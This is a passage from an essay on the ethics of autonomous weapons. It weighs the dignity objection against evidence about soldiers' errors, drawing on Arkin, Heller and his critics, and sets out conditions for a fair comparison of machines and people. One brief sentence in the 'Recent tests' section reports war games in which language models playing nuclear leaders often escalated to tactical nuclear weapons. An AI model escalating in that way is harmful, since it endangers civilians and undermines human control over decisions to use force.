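| Whoever decides must grasp what a life is worth (Asaro, Heyns) | Respects dignity if eight seconds allowed a real decision | Violates dignity, unless the commander's order counts as the decision |
| People must not become objects or data (Ulgen, campaigners) | Doubtful, since the officer saw only shapes in a box | Violates dignity |
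| Killing must be a relation between persons (Sparrow) | A very thin relation | None, unless it runs through the commander |
| The target must have some chance of mercy (Heyns) | A small chance | Only if someone is watching and can call off the attack |
| People must not hand over such decisions (Saxon) | The officer decides, with little time to think | The officer has no decision to make; the commander made a general one |
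| Machines must act as a responsible combatant would (Leonard Kahn) | Meets the standard | Meets the standard |

The officer's strike is a harder case for the main argument than the software's. Heyns says a human power to override a machine must be real, and that it is an illusion if everything happens too fast for a person to decide. If eight seconds is too short, both strikes violate the soldiers' dignity, and having a person approve the attack did not help them. If eight seconds is enough because the officer could have stopped to think about the four lives, then the argument depends heavily on a thought the officer probably didn't have. The commander, who had all morning to consider who might be in the valley, may have thought about them more.

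An ammunition carrier who survived fifty meters away would not know whether the weapon that killed his friends was operating autonomously or by remote control. Deane-Peter Baker makes this point in *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (The Strategy Bridge, 2018). He expects armies to prefer weapons that can operate either way, so outsiders usually won't be able to tell whether a strike violated anyone's dignity. A violation can be real even if nobody detects it, as when a peeping Tom is never caught. But Baker thinks such violations are an awkward basis for rules that enemies have to enforce against each other. An inspector could check the drone's records after the war, if the army kept them and agreed to hand them over.

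If everything else is equal, there is still some reason to prefer the officer. A person might notice that one of the four figures was very small, or that the crew had started to walk away with their hands up. Even Kahn could agree, since he allows that sending a machine might express contempt, and here sending one would make no civilian safer.

Now suppose the software is more accurate, so that its strikes carry a 1 percent risk to the farmer instead of 2 percent. Over a thousand such strikes, the software would hit about ten farmers and the hurried officers would hit about twenty. Kahn's principle then favors the software, but Heyns would still refuse to use it without meaningful human control. He points out that human rights law forbids torture even when it might save lives, and that people accept limits on mass surveillance even though more of it might stop some attacks.

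The comparison with torture is not very close. Torture does something terrible to a person that nobody may lawfully do. The mortar crew would be killed lawfully in either case, and only the way they were selected would differ. The ten farmers have dignity too, and their deaths seem too great a loss to accept for that difference, especially when the alternative to selection by a machine is eight seconds of an officer's attention.

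Armies can often avoid the choice. The software could find the mortar and estimate the risk, and an officer handling one request instead of six could take a minute to look. Heyns does not object to this, and it might be safer for the farmers than either of the original strikes. The dilemma remains when a minute is too long because the mortar is hitting a crowded street, or when jamming has cut the link to the drone. For those cases, a commander has to decide beforehand whether to let the software attack, knowing that people may die either way.

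## How human soldiers compare

In the case of the mortar crew, it was only a supposition that the software put the farmer at half the risk that the hurried officer did. Knowing whether real machines would wrongly kill fewer people than real soldiers do requires evidence about both, but critics of autonomous weapons have mostly examined the machines. Many of them assume that a human decision brings judgment, compassion and restraint.

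### Arkin's argument and the Army's survey

The roboticist Ronald Arkin challenged this assumption early on. He expected robots to obey the law of war better than soldiers do, though not to behave perfectly. A robot would not shoot out of anger, fear or frustration. Because no one dies when a robot is destroyed, an army could also program it to hold its fire when a frightened soldier would shoot. Schieman, summarizing the argument, finds it hard to imagine a better moral reason to adopt such weapons than their potential to reduce avoidable harm.

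To show how soldiers behave, Arkin used a survey by a US Army mental health team in Iraq in 2006. The team anonymously surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines about their views on the treatment of civilians and whether they had mistreated any.

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| All noncombatants should be treated as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
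| Torture should be allowed if it will save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 55% | 40% |

About 10 percent of the troops surveyed said they had needlessly damaged Iraqi property or hit or kicked a noncombatant. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to have done so as those with low levels.

The answers are disturbing, but troops don't necessarily act on their attitudes. More than half did not agree that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect, though some of them may have had no firm view. About nine in ten reported none of this mistreatment. The true rate of mistreatment may be higher than reported, since people have reasons to hide misconduct even in an anonymous survey.

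More importantly, the survey did not measure how often troops shot civilians, which is the figure needed to compare them with an autonomous weapon. A soldier might kick someone during a house search, but an armed drone cannot search houses, so such abuse is a poor basis for comparison. The survey does show that soldiers' restraint is not guaranteed and that anger makes it less likely.

### The soldier whom critics imagine

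The law professor Kevin Jon Heller makes the fullest case of this kind in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He argues that critics compare machines with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, controls his fear and anger, and does what he means to do. Critics rarely describe this soldier outright, but Heller finds him implied in their examples.

In one of these, from Human Rights Watch, a frightened mother runs after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier could recognize her fear and their game, whereas a machine might detect two armed people and a third running toward it. Heller accepts that a person could understand the scene better than a machine if the guns look real and the mother says nothing clear. But he then describes a more realistic soldier, a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and recently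 saw a friend die. There is fighting all around him, and the boys are fifteen. To spare them, the soldier has to read the mother's face correctly, recognize that the boys are playing, conclude that they pose no threat, and lower his weapon before he fires by reflex.

Heller supports this picture with several kinds of research:

- *Stereotypes.* American military cadets mistook tools for guns more often after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing.
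- *Stress.* Army Rangers and Navy SEALs took tests of attention, memory and reasoning during a harsh combat exercise with little sleep. The researchers judged the decline in their performance to be greater than alcohol intoxication would cause.
- *Fear.* Police officers in a state of high anxiety made the wrong decision about whether to shoot in almost 20 percent of cases, nearly twice the rate of calmer officers. Their errors included shooting suspects who were surrendering.
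- *Obedience.* In a Norwegian study, 59 percent of severely sleep-deprived cadets were willing to follow an order to shoot at people whom they could not positively identify as combatants.

He adds cases from real wars. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military expected a suicide attack from a car of the same make and model as the one it hit, in the same place. The operators discounted signs that they had the wrong car, such as people moving unexpectedly in the compound. The general who investigated blamed *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes.

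Heller doubts that training can solve these problems. In a realistic simulation of air defense at sea, experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees. The US Army has found that methods such as considering the opposite of one's first decision take time that soldiers in combat may not have.

He is somewhat too pessimistic about training. He reports that police officers in a shooting simulation mistakenly shot Black men more often than white men, but the 2002 experiment he cites tested students and other civilians. When the same psychologists later tested police officers, they found much less bias in the officers' final decisions to shoot. The West Point cadets who resisted wrong advice from an AI also give some reason for hope.

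The evidence on fear and exhaustion is a good reason to take people out of danger, but remote control does that too. The operator of a remotely controlled robot can also wait to see whether a man is reaching for a gun or a phone, since only the robot is at risk. Heller reports that in an Army simulation with 2,000 soldiers, a quarter could not hit six targets out of ten. Software that steadies the aim would help with this, and a person could still choose the target. But remote control did not prevent confirmation bias in Kabul, where the people who made the mistake were operating a drone from a distance.

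Heller argues that the law of war does not require compassion, that anger and stress do more harm in battle than compassion does good, and that sparing an enemy can lead to other deaths. The first claim is right, but it does not address the view that soldiers should do better than the law requires. Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, suggests that machines could follow every rule of war and still conflict with the humanitarian ethos behind the rules.

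### What the replies dispute

In 2025 the *Harvard National Security Journal* published two replies to Heller and a rejoinder. Neither reply disputes his evidence about soldiers. Schwarz and Renic, in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, agree that soldiers are biased and fallible, and say that no critique they know of depends on soldiers being good. They object to his evidence about machines, how he compares machines with people, and the treatment of performance as the only standard.

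Schwarz and Renic rightly criticize some of Heller's evidence on machines. To show that software recognizes objects as well as people do, Heller cites a Chinese company's system that sorted photographs of consumer products with 94.78 percent accuracy. To show that a machine could tell a toy gun from a real one, he cites a threat detector that recognizes certain weapons with nearly 95 percent certainty. Schwarz and Renic point out that the threat detector's figure comes from a company's promotional video, and that the product was meant for places like shopping malls and hotels.

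Even with a sound figure of 95 percent, nobody can judge a recognition system without knowing how many civilians are nearby. Suppose software correctly classifies 95 percent of fighters and 95 percent of civilians, and it scans a town of 10,000 people, 100 of whom are fighters. It will flag 95 fighters and 495 civilians, so about 84 percent of the people it flags will be civilians. A soldier with the same accuracy would do just as badly, so the calculation does not favor people over machines. Heller's list of human biases includes neglecting background numbers such as the number of civilians nearby.

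Schwarz and Renic also call it "an article of faith" that autonomous weapons will one day behave better than soldiers. AI has improved so much that their description now seems too dismissive, at least for recognizing objects. The improvement may not carry over to a battlefield, where the enemy hides and sets traps.

Bo (2025) points out in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that armies keep few statistics on how often people choose the wrong target, so there is no clear benchmark for judging machines. Human errors are also increasingly hard to separate from machine errors, because programmers choose the data, software proposes a target, and an officer approves it. Some human mistakes are "forced", meaning that earlier faults in the system made them inevitable. Bo therefore proposes studying how the whole arrangement of people and machines fails.

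In his rejoinder, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) accepts that companies exaggerate and that the lack of statistics is a real problem. But he maintains that experiments show how soldiers are likely to err. He also argues that armies can train machines in more situations than they can train soldiers, and can never train soldiers under a realistic fear of death. He would compare people and machines situation by situation, allowing an army to use an autonomous weapon only where it has proved that the weapon obeys the law at least as well as soldiers would. He thinks weapons could meet this standard soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps only decades from now, or never, in close fighting in cities.

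This answers much of Bo's objection, because one can compare teams as well as individuals. An officer with targeting software might do better or worse than one without it, and either might do better or worse than the software alone. Heller adds that if the software is accurate, the team's errors may come from the person, because people sometimes reject good advice.

The disagreement about performance seems to be partly about moral principle. Schwarz and Renic think it matters that a machine has no conception of the value of life or the horror of a violent death, and that the law of war was written for flawed human beings. Heller asks how understanding these things makes war less violent. That is a fair question when Schwarz and Renic predict that machines will make war crueler, as they sometimes do, because evidence could prove that prediction wrong. But they also seem to think that a machine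 without this understanding should not kill, even if fewer people would die. Heller complains that no evidence could refute his critics' position. That would be a serious fault in a prediction, but it is normal for a moral principle, just as casualty figures could not refute the principle that torture is wrong.

### What a fair comparison needs

In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller (2022) described systematic comparison of autonomous weapons with soldiers as "completely absent" from the debate. A fair comparison would have to meet four conditions.

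The machine and the people must be compared on the same mission, because a weapon's record against ships doesn't show how it would perform in a crowded street. The comparison should also use the people an army would send instead of the machine. For some missions that means exhausted infantry, but for others it means a rested operator with a remotely controlled drone, who is harder to outperform.

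They must also have *the same information*. Even the order in which people receive it matters. In experiments, operators of the Patriot air-defense system misjudged more or fewer aircraft depending on whether a misleading clue came early or late. If a machine does better only because it has a thermal camera, or soldiers do better only because they heard a radio warning, giving the other the same camera or warning could remove the advantage.

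A fair comparison would count both kinds of error, attacking the wrong people and failing to attack the right ones. Suppose that 1,000 cars pass a checkpoint and ten of them carry bombs. Soldiers wrongly fire on three cars and stop eight of the bombers. A machine wrongly fires on only one car but stops four bombers, so it lets six bombs through instead of two. Whether the soldiers or the machine would be better for civilians depends mostly on where those bombs go off.

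The law also sets a minimum standard of reliability that does not depend on how soldiers perform. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* points out that the ban on indiscriminate attacks requires attacks to be directed at a specific target, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that with a sufficiently unreliable weapon. Such a weapon would be unlawful even if the soldiers it replaced performed worse. Bo notes that states have not agreed on how much error is too much.

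The last condition is to include *the people who design and launch the machine*. The best reason for this comes from Heller himself, who insists that an autonomous weapon decides nothing, and that when one kills, the decision belongs to whoever determined which kinds of people and objects it would attack. If so, he can't count human bias only against soldiers. The commander who launches the machine and the engineers who program it are human too, and their mistakes should count against the machine.

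One of Heller's examples shows why. Using a scenario from the think tank RAND, he describes a commander who learns that three enemy officials are traveling in a white Jeep with a black roof. The commander sends a drone to destroy such a Jeep, which turns out to be carrying civilians. Most cars in the area look like that, and the commander never checked. An autonomous drone with perfect vision would not have prevented this mistake. If its orders were to attack any white Jeep with a black roof, it might have repeated it several times in an afternoon. The school in Minab is a similar case, because an accurate missile could not correct an outdated record.

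Programmers of autonomous weapons work in quiet offices, and colleagues can check their decisions for months before the weapon is used. Their errors should therefore be rarer than a frightened recruit's, but each error can recur in every copy of the weapon.

Counting mistakes per attack is also not enough if cheap machines lead to more attacks or more wars. The most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons, according to Heller, is that democratic governments may find it easier to start a war if machines reduce casualties. He replies that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect, which is probably true but does not make the effect less harmful.

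### Recent tests

The 2025 West Point experiment meets some of these conditions, since everyone had the same task and the researchers recorded both too much and too little trust in the advice. But the experimenters decided in advance when the "AI" would be right, so the results show how well people use a machine's advice, not whether a machine would do better.

The Pentagon's 2024 figures for Maven are closer to a direct comparison. Human analysts recognized objects more reliably than the software did, though current software might well do better than the analysts. But an overall score does not show which errors would have killed civilians.

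Researchers have also tested language models' judgment in war games. In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers against each other and often escalated to using tactical nuclear weapons. No people played the same crises, so the games cannot show whether humans would have been more restrained. The games also tested strategy, which is a different skill from telling civilians from combatants.

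None of these tests meets all four conditions. An army could run a better one using recordings of several hundred real encounters in which investigators later established who was a civilian. It would show the same recordings to tired soldiers and rested remote operators, run the software on them, and record whether each would fire. The people who normally write the software's orders would have to write them for the test, without knowing who was a civilian. The results would be much more useful than a vendor's accuracy figure, although the soldiers would still not be afraid of dying and no enemy would be trying to fool the software.

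### Whether lives saved can outweigh dignity

If fair tests showed that an autonomous weapon wrongly killed far fewer people than soldiers did on the same missions, the objection that machines cannot tell civilians from fighters well enough would not hold for that weapon on those missions. Heller thinks the duty to take constant care to spare civilians would even require armies to use the weapon.

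The result would not refute the argument from human dignity, since better aim does not help a machine understand what a life is worth. It would matter only if saving lives can outweigh the violation of dignity.

Some opponents of autonomous weapons, including Daniele Amoroso and colleagues, whom Heller quotes, hold that respect for dignity gives a reason to forbid these weapons that no improvement in their performance could override. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus imagines a technologically perfect killer robot that fully obeys the law of war, and thinks one could still oppose it. One defense of this view is that dignity protects people precisely by limiting what others may do to them for the sake of a better overall outcome. If a large enough benefit could always justify an exception, dignity would not protect people when they most needed it.

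Others weigh dignity against lives. Robert Sparrow thinks autonomous weapons are wrong in themselves, but accepts that there would be a strong case for using them if they killed fewer noncombatants. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think reducing civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 might well justify using machines that cannot act for the right reasons. People already make smaller trades of this kind. An essay in Defense One (2015) gives the example of airport searches, where passengers give up some dignity for security.

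The airport comparison is imperfect because a search protects the passengers who submit to it, whereas an enemy soldier would lose his dignity, without having agreed to it, mainly to protect the civilians around him. But the civilians did not agree to die to preserve his dignity, and they have dignity too.

Heller believes that nobody can rebut the absolute view, because people either accept its premises or reject them. But one can still ask its defenders to accept its consequences. In the case with 10,000 deaths, they would have to tell 9,000 families that their relatives died so that humans rather than machines would choose which enemy soldiers to kill, even though those soldiers would have been lawful targets in either case. This consequence is very hard to accept, and the weighing view is more convincing when the difference in deaths is so large.

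The argument that saving lives outweighs dignity is less convincing when the difference in deaths is small. If machines reduced civilian deaths from 1,000 to 990, the gain might be only measurement error, and an army could reasonably decide that dignity mattered more. Someone who weighs dignity against lives can therefore still ask for a clear margin, and for better evidence than anyone has published so far.

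The conflict may also arise less often than the argument suggests. Heller expects machines to outperform people first in the air and at sea, where the targets are mostly aircraft, missiles and ships. People aboard aircraft and ships die too, but the weapon does not select them individually. Dignity matters most where a machine must choose among individual people in a street, and Heller himself thinks machines may never do that as well as soldiers.
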